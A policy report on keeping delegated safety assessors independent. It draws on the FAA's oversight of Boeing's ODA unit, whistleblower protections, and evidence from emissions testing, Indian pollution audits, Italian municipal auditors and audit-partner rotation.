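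A similar case arose after the reforms. The FAA (2025) said that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. The agency proposed $3.1 million in fines, all against the company, for this and other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised the unit, and the FAA had issued two notices on interference. The reforms did not stop people from applying pressure, but the unit member still reached an unwelcome finding and the FAA learned about the pressure, as intended. One case is not enough to tell whether members now resist more often than they did in 2016.

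In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)). The FAA's ability to judge the results is in doubt, however. A month later the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those oversight processes were not effective. According to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026), the inspector general has since opened another audit of how the agency oversees manufacturers, while the FAA is returning more self-certification authority to Boeing. The reforms look sensible, but nobody has yet shown with figures that they reduced interference.

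### Signs that the separation exists only on paper

A company can change its organisation chart without changing working relationships. The expert panel found this to some extent at Boeing, where some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures also still described the previous structure. An inspector can look for signs like these without relying on anyone to complain.

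| Sign | How to check | Example from Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| The old supervisor still directs the work | Ask unit members who gave them their last few assignments | Engineers still reported to their previous managers (FAA's expert panel) |
| Members report to managers whom the FAA has not approved for the role | Compare the approved list with the people who actually supervise | Members of two units did so from November 2017 to July 2019 (FAA) |
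| A manager outside the unit judges the delegated work | Read the audit records and recent appraisals | The supervisors who controlled members' pay took part in annual audits of their findings (FAA's expert panel) |
| One person designs an item and approves it | Match the names on drawings with the names on approvals | The inspector general confirmed several instances (World of Aviation) |
| The company cannot tell whether the separation works | Ask for figures from before and after the change | Boeing gave the panel none (FAA's expert panel) |

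Boeing has to audit each year how its engineers perform their delegated work. It included the engineer's company supervisor in these audits, so what looks like a safeguard gave a manager with power over the engineer's career a formal occasion to comment on the engineer's findings. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the unit from the audits.

Pressure can also reach a unit through the regulator. FAA employees told the panel of cases in which Boeing had settled a dispute with FAA managers, who overruled the unit member and the agency's own oversight team without consulting either. No reporting line inside Boeing could have prevented that. If companies find they can appeal quietly to a senior official, unit members will learn that a difficult finding may not be worth the trouble. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding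 a disputed question.

### What distance costs

Unit members who sit apart from the designers may know less about the design, because they see it late, through documents that the applicant wrote, and miss the conversations in which engineers admit what worries them. The expert panel found evidence of this problem. Unit members and other engineers were hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and some people regarded a heated discussion as interference in itself. In parts of the company, engineers could not exchange information openly with unit members during the design phase, which the panel thought might be hampering the engineering. Some unit members outside Washington State felt isolated and had little organised mentoring.

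Expertise was already getting scarcer. Experienced staff had left or retired during the pandemic, and the remaining experts had to take on more of the delegated work, which left them less time to train successors. Full separation could make recruitment even harder if good engineers had to give up design work to join the unit.

These are good reasons to keep unit members close to the design, but not to let design managers control their careers. A unit member can attend design reviews and read early drafts while someone in the unit sets his or her pay. Unit members who are close to the design can also still misjudge it, as one did in 2013 by accepting Boeing's description of MCAS.

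Advice is harder to handle, because an engineer who has told a colleague how to fix a test report will find it awkward to reject the report a month later. The panel still wanted unit members to mentor other engineers and help them develop their showings, and believed they could do so without undue influence. The safest arrangement is for a unit member who has helped substantially with a showing to pass the finding to someone else in the unit. A unit as large as Boeing's can usually do this, except perhaps in its rarest specialisms. A two-person unit often cannot, in which case the FAA would have to make the finding itself.

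## Protecting assessors from retaliation and letting them go straight to the regulator

A unit member who is pressured needs someone to report it to and some assurance that reporting it will not end his or her career. The FAA's fullest published procedure for this is in Notice 8100.19, its 2024 notice on interference. A unit member can report interference internally, to the FAA team that oversees the company, or to the FAA's hotline. The company must also let people outside the unit report interference they witness.

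### From allegation to answer

The FAA set a time limit for each stage of a complaint made to the company.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the FAA's oversight team about the allegation | The company | 2 business days | Runs alongside the investigation |
| Investigate | An ODA administrator at the company | 30 days | 30 |
| Report the results | The company | 15 days | 45 |
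| Review the report and propose an answer | The FAA's oversight team | 30 days | 75 |
| Agree or disagree with the proposed answer | The FAA's Interference Review Team | 30 days | 105 |
| Send the FAA's position to the company | The FAA's oversight team | 15 days | 120 |

The process can therefore take about 120 days without anyone missing a deadline. It can take longer because the oversight team can extend the company's 30 days, and the notice doesn't limit the extension. If the FAA rejects the company's report, it can ask for a meeting within another 15 days, but there is no deadline for any steps after that. The notice also doesn't require anyone to suspend the disputed finding or reverse a change to the unit member's job in the meantime. If a manager pushes through the approval of a finished aircraft in January, the FAA might not answer until May, after the aircraft has been carrying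 passengers for months.

Going directly to the FAA makes less difference than one might expect, because the agency's role is to make sure the company investigates, so it sends the complaint back to the company. The company's 30 days start when it receives the request, and the notice sets no deadline for the FAA to send it.

The greatest risk of bias comes from the company investigating itself. The administrator in charge has to decide whether their own employer broke the rules, when the penalty could be a fine or the loss of the ODA. The notice makes no separate arrangement for complaints about the administrator or the administrator's superiors.

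Two FAA reviews are supposed to correct for this. The oversight team proposes a response to the company, and the Interference Review Team, a group inside the agency's aviation safety branch, has to consider it before it is sent. The second review is meant to ensure that findings of no interference "are supported by the facts". Those findings deserve the scrutiny because a company has an incentive to clear itself. The second review also offers some protection if the oversight team has grown too close to the company.

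However, both teams start from evidence that the company selected and wrote up. The notice does not require either team to interview the complainant. It also does not require the company to show the complainant its report before sending it, or anyone to tell the complainant the outcome. Requiring the FAA to interview the complainant before accepting a finding of no interference would solve much of this problem with little extra work.

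The company must correct any interference it finds. It is supposed to look for the root cause, decide whether the problem is systemic and check that the remedy worked. When it assesses how well it monitors and corrects interference, it must seek the views of unit members who reported interference. Each year it must send the FAA a summary of every allegation, including those it rejected. The oversight teams pass the number of allegations to the FAA's ODA office each quarter, even if it is zero. These figures could reveal a company that rejects nearly every complaint, or one where nobody ever complains, but the notice does not require the FAA to publish them.

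### What counts as reprisal

The notice's examples of reprisal include changing a unit member's employment status, pay, duties, work location or "retention status", which covers the person's place in the order of layoffs. It protects people who are only considering a report as well as those who have made one. That matters because a manager who hears that someone may complain has the strongest reason to act before they do.

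To establish reprisal, an investigator generally has to show that the person made or planned a protected report, that the manager knew or suspected it, and that the manager then took action against the person, at least partly because of the report. The report and the action are usually on record. The manager's knowledge and motive are harder to prove, especially when the action is a mediocre appraisal or a dull assignment that the person might have received anyway. The notice sets no standard of proof, so a company can clear itself by finding the evidence inconclusive.

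The protection also has a gap, because the notice describes reprisal as punishment for reporting a concern "related to interference". A unit member might tell the FAA that a test method is unsound without alleging that anyone applied pressure. Punishing that person could still count as interference, because it could influence later findings, but the investigator would have to argue that.

### Talking to the FAA without permission

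Most doubts about a finding begin as questions too small for a formal complaint. A unit member may want to know how the FAA interprets a rule, or whether another company has solved the same problem. In 2020 Congress required that unit members be able to communicate freely with the agency. Under the notice, each company's procedures manual must state that unit members may speak to the oversight team or other FAA staff "without restriction". They may do so for any purpose and need not ask their administrator first.

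The company may still recommend that people seek guidance internally before they call the agency. It may circulate the FAA's answers so that all unit members work from the same advice. Sharing them is sensible, although if few people work in a specialty, an answer may reveal who asked the question. The FAA should take questions about schedules and corrective actions to the unit's administrator, but the company cannot stop agency staff from contacting a unit member.

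Routine contact has an advantage over a complaint system, because a unit member who speaks to the FAA every week does not stand out by calling about a problem. The agency can also learn of a technical doubt before anyone has committed to a schedule. Free communication helps when an assessor already has a doubt and the company would prefer to settle it internally. A right to call the FAA would not have helped in the case of MCAS, because the unit member who accepted Boeing's description of the software in 2013 felt no need to question it.

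The value of a right to contact the FAA directly also depends on FAA staff having time to answer and managers who support them. The expert panel found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled unit members without consulting them. When that happens, the right can lose its value even if nobody forbids unit members to call.

### After the notice lapsed

The FAA lists Notice 8100.19 as cancelled on 7 September 2025. Its main replacement is ODA Order 8100.15C, dated 1 October 2025. The order covers interference as well as unit members' communication with the FAA, according to a November 2025 Federal Register announcement.

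The order incorporated only part of the notice. According to the FAA's *Crosswalk*, a July 2025 guide to what became of earlier policies, the rules on the Interference Review Team stayed in the notice, which lapsed two months later. Slides from the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025) list a further notice, 8100.21, intended to keep the review team going, but the FAA's page for the cancelled notice lists no successor. The review team is the only part of the procedure that checks the oversight team's judgement, so anyone inspecting the scheme should ask for the document that now governs it.

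The company's own duties are more secure, because they are written into its FAA-approved procedures manual and do not lapse when a notice expires. According to the FAA, companies have 12 months from the new order's effective date to submit revised manuals, and the agency has 15 months from that date to approve them. The old order, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013), formally remained in force until 30 March 2026. Some companies may therefore work under older manuals into 2027, so an inspector should check the deadlines for a complaint in the manual in force at their company.

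The FAA has both weakened and strengthened the policy since 2023. Its 2023 notice described the unit as "an independent entity within the organization" when it exercises a delegated function, while the 2024 notice describes it as "a defined group of individuals". The 2024 notice also says that pressure "from the ODA holder" must not interfere with unit members, where the 2023 notice referred to pressure of any kind. The narrower wording may only reflect legal caution, but it leaves out pressure that reaches a unit member through the FAA's own managers.

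The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026) made training stricter by requiring unit members and administrators to take a yearly course on the ban on interference and how to report it. Anyone who does not complete the course may not make findings until they do. The requirement does not cover supervisors outside the unit, who are the most likely to apply pressure.

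### The nuclear rules and Millstone

American nuclear regulation has a longer history of protecting employees who raise safety concerns. Under 10 CFR 50.7, a rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant's operator and its contractors may not dismiss or otherwise penalise an employee for reporting a possible violation to the employer or to the NRC. The rule also protects employees who tell their employer that a task is unlawful and then refuse to do it. It forbids employment contracts and settlements that would discourage anyone from going to the NRC.

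In the nuclear system, different agencies handle the employee's remedy and the operator's punishment. The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay and damages. The NRC can investigate the same events and fine the operator or act against its licence. An employee can therefore win compensation even if the NRC takes no action, and the NRC can penalise an operator even after the employee has settled.

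Most nuclear operators also run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of command that investigates complaints, often confidentially. The NRC encourages these programmes but does not generally require them. Like the ODA administrator's investigation, they depend on the company's willingness to hear about its own problems.

At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, an engineer named George Galatis spent years pressing the operator about its practice of moving all of a reactor's fuel into the storage pool at once during refuelling. *Time* put his case on its cover in March 1996. Later that year, a review group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that dissenting views had not been tolerated at the plant for at least several years. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the operator to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to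 hire an independent organisation, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee it.

The overseer, a firm called Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed workers and examined how the operator dealt with their complaints. It assessed whether employees were willing to raise concerns, whether line managers resolved them, whether the concerns programme worked, and whether senior managers could recognise and fix problems in a particular department. The oversight was to last until the operator's performance showed that it had corrected the original problems. The NRC lifted the order in early 1999.

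Millstone is encouraging but weak evidence for outside oversight. The operator replaced many of its managers in the same period, and all three reactors were shut down and needed the NRC's permission to restart. Few companies have such a strong reason to satisfy an overseer, and nobody can separate the consultants' effect from the shutdown's. The design is still worth copying for a company whose internal investigations have lost credibility, because the investigators had no product to deliver and the regulator judged the working climate as a whole without waiting for someone to prove a case of retaliation.

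The NRC has since used the same idea in a milder form. In 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant were working in a "chilled" environment, meaning they were reluctant to raise concerns, and asked for a plan to correct it. The FAA could likewise ask a company for a plan when an anonymous survey of its staff gives alarming results, without trying to find out who had answered.

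### How often protection works

Unit members who suffer retaliation for reporting a safety violation can also seek a personal remedy by complaining to the Department of Labor under AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law of 2000. The law originally protected employees of airlines and their contractors, and Congress extended it to employees of aircraft manufacturers in 2020. Unit members must file the complaint within 90 days of the retaliation, but the FAA may take 120 days to answer under the interference procedure, so those who wait for its answer can lose the right to claim. Any company or regulator that explains the procedure to unit members should tell them this at the start.

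The best available guide to how such claims turn out is the record of cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at listed companies and uses AIR21's procedure and burden of proof. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals in decisions from the law's first three years. Moberly also found that officials had read the law's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied them.

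Employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves the weaker ones for a decision, so these rates do not mean that more than nine in ten complaints were baseless or that the law failed that often. Fraud cases may also differ from safety cases, and the decisions are about two decades old. In 2024 the Supreme Court made Sarbanes-Oxley claims somewhat easier by ruling that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Still, the odds in those early years would not have reassured an assessor.

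People who report wrongdoing are often punished for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who were publicly named as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The sample includes only frauds that became public, so it leaves out employees whose companies listened and dealt with the matter quietly.

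Internal channels look better in research that covers ordinary reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) analysed more than a million internal hotline reports from employees of American public companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years. The study was observational, so better-run companies may simply attract more reports. Even so, it is evidence against treating a high number of complaints as a sign of a bad company, a mistake a regulator could easily make with the FAA's quarterly totals.

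Rewards seem to bring more people forward. Health care employees who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reached a similar conclusion using differences in how American appeals courts interpreted the same reward law. Employees filed more lawsuits where the courts' interpretations made the incentives stronger, and the government joined a larger share of those lawsuits.

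Rewards are harder to apply to delegated safety assessment than to fraud, because a unit member who prevents a bad approval may leave no money to recover and share. A regulator could pay a share of the fine instead, as American law allows for vehicle defects. In 2021 the US road safety agency awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. But reporting faults is already a unit member's job, and a large reward might tempt someone to delay a report until the violation had grown. Rewards make more sense for other employees who see interference and have no duty to report it.

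### Designing the channel

An internal channel is faster, and a company that learns of pressure early can stop it before it distorts a finding. But the internal channel fails when the person applying the pressure is senior enough to influence the investigation. A scheme therefore needs both an internal channel and a direct one, and assessors should be free to use either first. Someone outside the company should also investigate complaints made through the direct channel, at least when they concern senior managers or the administrator. The FAA's procedure lets assessors choose the channel but does not usually provide an outside investigator.

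Larger companies often offer several ways to report. At the FAA's 2025 webinar, GE Aerospace described a system with many entry points and a single office that sorts the reports, and called a culture of open reporting without retaliation the "real challenge". It said it relied mainly on culture surveys to check that the system worked. Such surveys can detect fear, but a regulator would also want to compare the later pay and assignments of people who reported with those of similar colleagues who did not. Few companies would have enough cases in a single year to support a firm conclusion, though the FAA could pool their cases.

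Anonymous reporting is safer for employees, but it makes their complaints harder to investigate. An investigator cannot easily ask follow-up questions, such as which meeting the person meant, and pressure on one unit member is often impossible to describe without identifying that person. Anonymity can also weaken legal protection, because an employee who never gave a name may struggle to prove that the manager knew who had complained. Confidential reporting, in which the regulator knows the name and withholds it from the company for as long as it can, is usually a better compromise. Notice 8100.19 does little to support confidentiality, since the company's first report to the FAA must state who was involved. Anonymous reports remain useful for detecting patterns, such as several complaints about the same site.

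The burden of proof probably matters more than any other choice, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Under both AIR21 and the nuclear statute, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This is a good model for delegated assessment because a company that keeps honest performance records can meet the standard, but will have difficulty if it first raises an assessor's faults just after a complaint.

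Damages compensate the assessor and are simple to pay, but a company may regard them as an acceptable price for removing someone strict. Reinstatement reverses the removal and shows other assessors that a complaint does not end a career. It works poorly if the old managers remain in charge, or if the case takes so long that the person has moved on. The company also chooses whom to put forward for the unit, so an assessor can regain the job without the authority to make findings. A reinstatement order should therefore restore the delegated role as well as the salary, unless the regulator itself doubts the person's competence. Where the relationship is beyond repair, damages large enough to cover a lost career are the better remedy.

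### Leaks and grievances

Companies have reason to worry that letting assessors contact the regulator directly will leak secrets, since an assessor may know a design in detail and a leaked document is hard to recover. But the regulator already has a legal right to inspect the company's records, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can face criminal penalties. The company can reasonably insist that assessors use a secure route and send only what the concern requires. It should not be able to use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from contacting the regulator at all, and the nuclear rule is a model for writing that limit into law. Disclosure to journalists or the public raises separate questions.

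The objection about grievances is stronger. Employees will bring disagreements over pay, promotion and personality to any channel that promises protection, and an employee who expects to be dismissed may file a safety report to make dismissal harder. Each allegation can also take up to a month of an administrator's work and may put a supervisor under suspicion of an offence that carries a personal penalty.

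A regulator can limit these costs by sorting complaints early and sending ordinary employment disputes elsewhere. It should be slow to dismiss a report because the assessor has a grievance, since anyone whose manager mistreated them for a strict finding will have one. The law already protects employers that can show they would have taken the same action anyway, and AIR21 lets the Department of Labor order a complainant to pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees if a claim is frivolous or in bad faith. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found no sign that stronger incentives had mainly attracted weak cases, since the share that ended in a settlement rose along with the number filed. Some unfounded complaints will still get through, and accused supervisors need a fair hearing and a prompt answer as much as their accusers do.

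## Choosing, paying and rotating outside assessors

An outside assessor has a reason to be lenient because the company it assesses can hire a different one next year, even though the company cannot demote it or cut its staff's pay. A regulator can weaken this incentive by choosing the assessor itself, changing who pays, or limiting how long an assessor stays with one client.

### Why fixing the fee is not enough

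Regulators often forbid fees that depend on the result. That protects the assessor's income from the current job, but a strict assessor can still lose the next one. Vehicle emissions testing in New York State shows how much the next job can matter. Private garages run the tests at a fee the state sets, about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so they cannot compete on price.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out by 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The test fee was small, but losing a regular customer was expensive because servicing and repairing one popular model cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

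Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Garages in busy areas might have seen cleaner cars or learned tricks from each other, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as police departments and electricity companies. These facilities had no customers to lose, and having more garages nearby did not make them more lenient.

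The study inferred leniency from pass rates and did not measure exhaust emissions. Still, the fleet comparison is hard to explain unless garages were trying to keep customers. The pattern also appeared even though the state audited every testing facility at least once in 2010. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found the same tendency in 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests, although Sweden had designed its market to reduce the temptation to break the rules.

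Licensing more assessors can make assessments less reliable if companies are free to choose among them. When the EU designated more notified bodies to relieve its bottleneck, it gained capacity but also gave manufacturers more opportunity to look for a lenient one.

Assessors may also hope to sell the client other services. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of outside monitors in several fields and found that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have that chance. Banning such sales usefully supplements any rule on fees, but assessors can still hope for repeat business.

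### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how companies choose and pay assessors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside body. Under this rule, the plants in the experiment hired private firms as their auditors. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

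The system had strong safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

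The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system, left the other 240 under the old one, and followed both groups through 2009 and 2010.

Plants in the new system could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited the same plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The auditors knew that re-checks were possible but not where they would happen.

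In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the re-check and divided it by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. This put all the pollutants on one scale. They then averaged the results into a score for each auditor, which made the score fairer because chance errors in both directions partly cancel out, while consistent under-reporting does not. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

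To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also re-checked a sample of its plants late in the second year, without telling the auditors beforehand. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% there. The auditors seem to have picked figures low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

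Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the new system.

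### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard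 deviations.

A second part of the project tested more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to its funder, gave preliminary results. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. The result suggests that more visits alone achieve little, but it does not prove that better audits work better than more inspections, since the project did not set out to compare them.

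Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audit system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, but they called these figures "far from definitive". The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people re-checking them.

### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the new system combined random assignment of assessors, a flat fee from the pool and re-checks at every plant. Separating their effects would have required a group of plants for each part, and 473 plants were too few to give meaningful results for so many groups.

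The parts probably also depended on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have helped auditors win work, even with the fee coming from a pool. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If the fee had not covered the laboratory work, assigned auditors would have struggled to do it properly.

The data contain some hints about the effects of the separate parts. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus helped, although the estimate assumes nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Tentative evidence also indicates that auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system after a re-check at one of their clients.

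Higher pay alone probably did little. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the average price under the old system. An auditor who thought only about the current job would, on average, have earned more by continuing to make up the numbers.

A reform in Italy better shows what assignment can do without the other changes. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their town's finances. A law of August 2011 replaced this with a random draw, and each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended. The national rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had already switched with towns still waiting to switch.

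The draw broke many personal ties. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% were reappointed for a second term, but afterwards both shares were about 1% or lower. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax from a wider base, without cutting spending.

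The Italian results also suggest that auditors had been lenient because they hoped to be reappointed. Under the old rules an auditor could serve two terms, so those in their first term still had a reason to please the mayor. The reform had a larger effect in towns where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term. Vannutelli treats this evidence as suggestive, and it fits how the New York garages behaved.

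The Italian study measured towns' finances, which are only an indirect sign of whether the auditors reported honestly. The reform also brought in many new auditors and ended reappointment, so its effects can't be attributed to random selection alone. Still, the study shows that taking the choice of auditor away from the client can make a difference without a bonus or a new payment system. The change was unpopular with the towns it constrained, and in 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

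### Who should pay

The evidence on payment is thinner than the evidence on choice, but payment seems to matter too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The brands they supplied nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Audits still recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. The study was observational and could not check whether auditors had missed anything, but it compared audits of the same factory, so the gap cannot be explained by the paying factories being better run.

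Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

A scheme has five main options for paying assessors.

| Who pays | For | Against |
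|---|---|---|
| The company, directly | It is simple, and whoever needs the assessment bears its cost | A strict assessor may lose its next contract, and companies can push the price below the cost of proper work |
| A central pool, funded by a set fee for each assessment | The assessor earns the same whatever it finds | Someone has to set the right fee, and a flat fee rewards doing as little as possible unless someone checks the work |
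| A levy on the whole industry | Income is steady, so assessors can keep specialists in years with little work | Companies that need few assessments subsidise the rest, and all of them will lobby over the rate |
| An insurer | It pays for accidents, so it wants to know the real risk | It has little reason to care about harm its policy does not cover, and may prefer to raise the premium than to stop a sale |
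| The regulator, from its own budget | The assessor works for the body that relies on its findings | Budget cuts can reduce the work, and a regulator in a hurry may favour assessors who approve quickly |

Paying assessors from a central pool is the best choice for routine assessments, provided that companies cannot also choose the assessor. The Gujarat experiment only partly supports this, because the money came from research funds. It therefore did not test whether plants would have accepted a bill from the pool, or whether a government would have kept the fee high enough for long. The fee needs to be checked regularly against the actual cost of the work, since assessors start inventing readings again if it is too low.

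A levy suits expensive, irregular work better than a fee for each assessment. If only two or three products a year need a demanding assessment, fees would leave assessors short of money in quiet years and tempted to seek other work from the companies they assess. With a levy, the regulator can pay for staff and equipment in advance.

Insurers have inspected boilers in the United States since the nineteenth century, and the arrangement works where accidents are fairly common and the losses are insurable. It works poorly for rare disasters, because an insurer with few past accidents to learn from cannot price the risk well. If a disaster would cost far more than the policy covers, the insurer also has no financial reason to prevent the harm beyond that limit. Insurers compete for customers too, so some may offer easy inspections, as the New York garages did.

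If the company must pay its assessor directly, it can still let someone else choose the assessor. American prosecutors use this arrangement when they require a company that has broken the law to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks whether it has reformed. According to Mondaq's *Succeeding Across a Monitor's Audiences*, the government appoints and oversees these independent monitors, but the company pays them. Under the procedure in the International Compliance Association's *External compliance monitoring*, the company may propose three candidates, and the Justice Department picks one after considering their integrity, expertise and conflicts of interest.

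When a company writes the shortlist from which a regulator chooses an assessor, it can exclude anyone it considers incompetent or likely to leak its secrets. It can also exclude anyone strict, and candidates who want to be on future lists have a reason to seem agreeable. The regulator should therefore be free to reject all the names and choose someone else.

### How to assign assessors

Random assignment works well when any qualified assessor can do the job. It prevents a company from rewarding leniency with more work and protects the regulator from accusations of favouritism. Most of the practical difficulties come from matching the assessor to the task, and the Italian draw offers some solutions.

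Auditors for towns with fewer than 5,000 people needed at least two years as certified accountants. For larger towns, they also needed experience as a municipal auditor, and for towns with more than 15,000 people, they needed ten years as an accountant and two earlier municipal appointments. A regulator could likewise hold a separate draw for each class of product and admit only assessors with the skills for that class.

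The Italian authorities drew three names for each post. The town had to take the first unless that person refused or had a conflict of interest, such as having recently sat on its council. About 20% of the people drawn first declined, most often because they lived far away. A fixed order of reserves keeps the process moving without giving the client a choice. The regulator should still record the reason for each refusal, since a company could make itself so difficult that strict assessors decline to work with it.

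Assignment and rotation can also give a complicated client an assessor who is unfamiliar with it. Knowing a client well may make an assessor too friendly, but it may also keep them from missing something. Vannutelli found that the Italian reform worked better with more expert auditors and saw this as a possible trade-off between bias and information.

### Rotation in financial auditing

Financial auditing has used rotation the longest. A scheme can rotate the individual in charge, usually a partner in the audit firm, or require the client to change firms. Replacing the partner ends a personal relationship, but the firm keeps the client and its fees. Changing firms also removes the prospect of those fees, but what the old firm learned about the client is lost.

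The United States requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead and reviewing partners on a listed company's audit must hand it over after five years and cannot return to it for another five. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of rotating firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

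The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate both their audit firm and the partners in charge of the audit. Since 2016, a firm has normally had to step down after ten years and stay away for four. Member countries may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it hires two firms to audit it jointly. The partners in charge must step down after seven years and stay away for three.

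Studies of rotation rules have found mixed results. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made corrections more often in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year. A departing partner has a reason to fix errors before a successor reads the files, and the successor looks at the accounts afresh.

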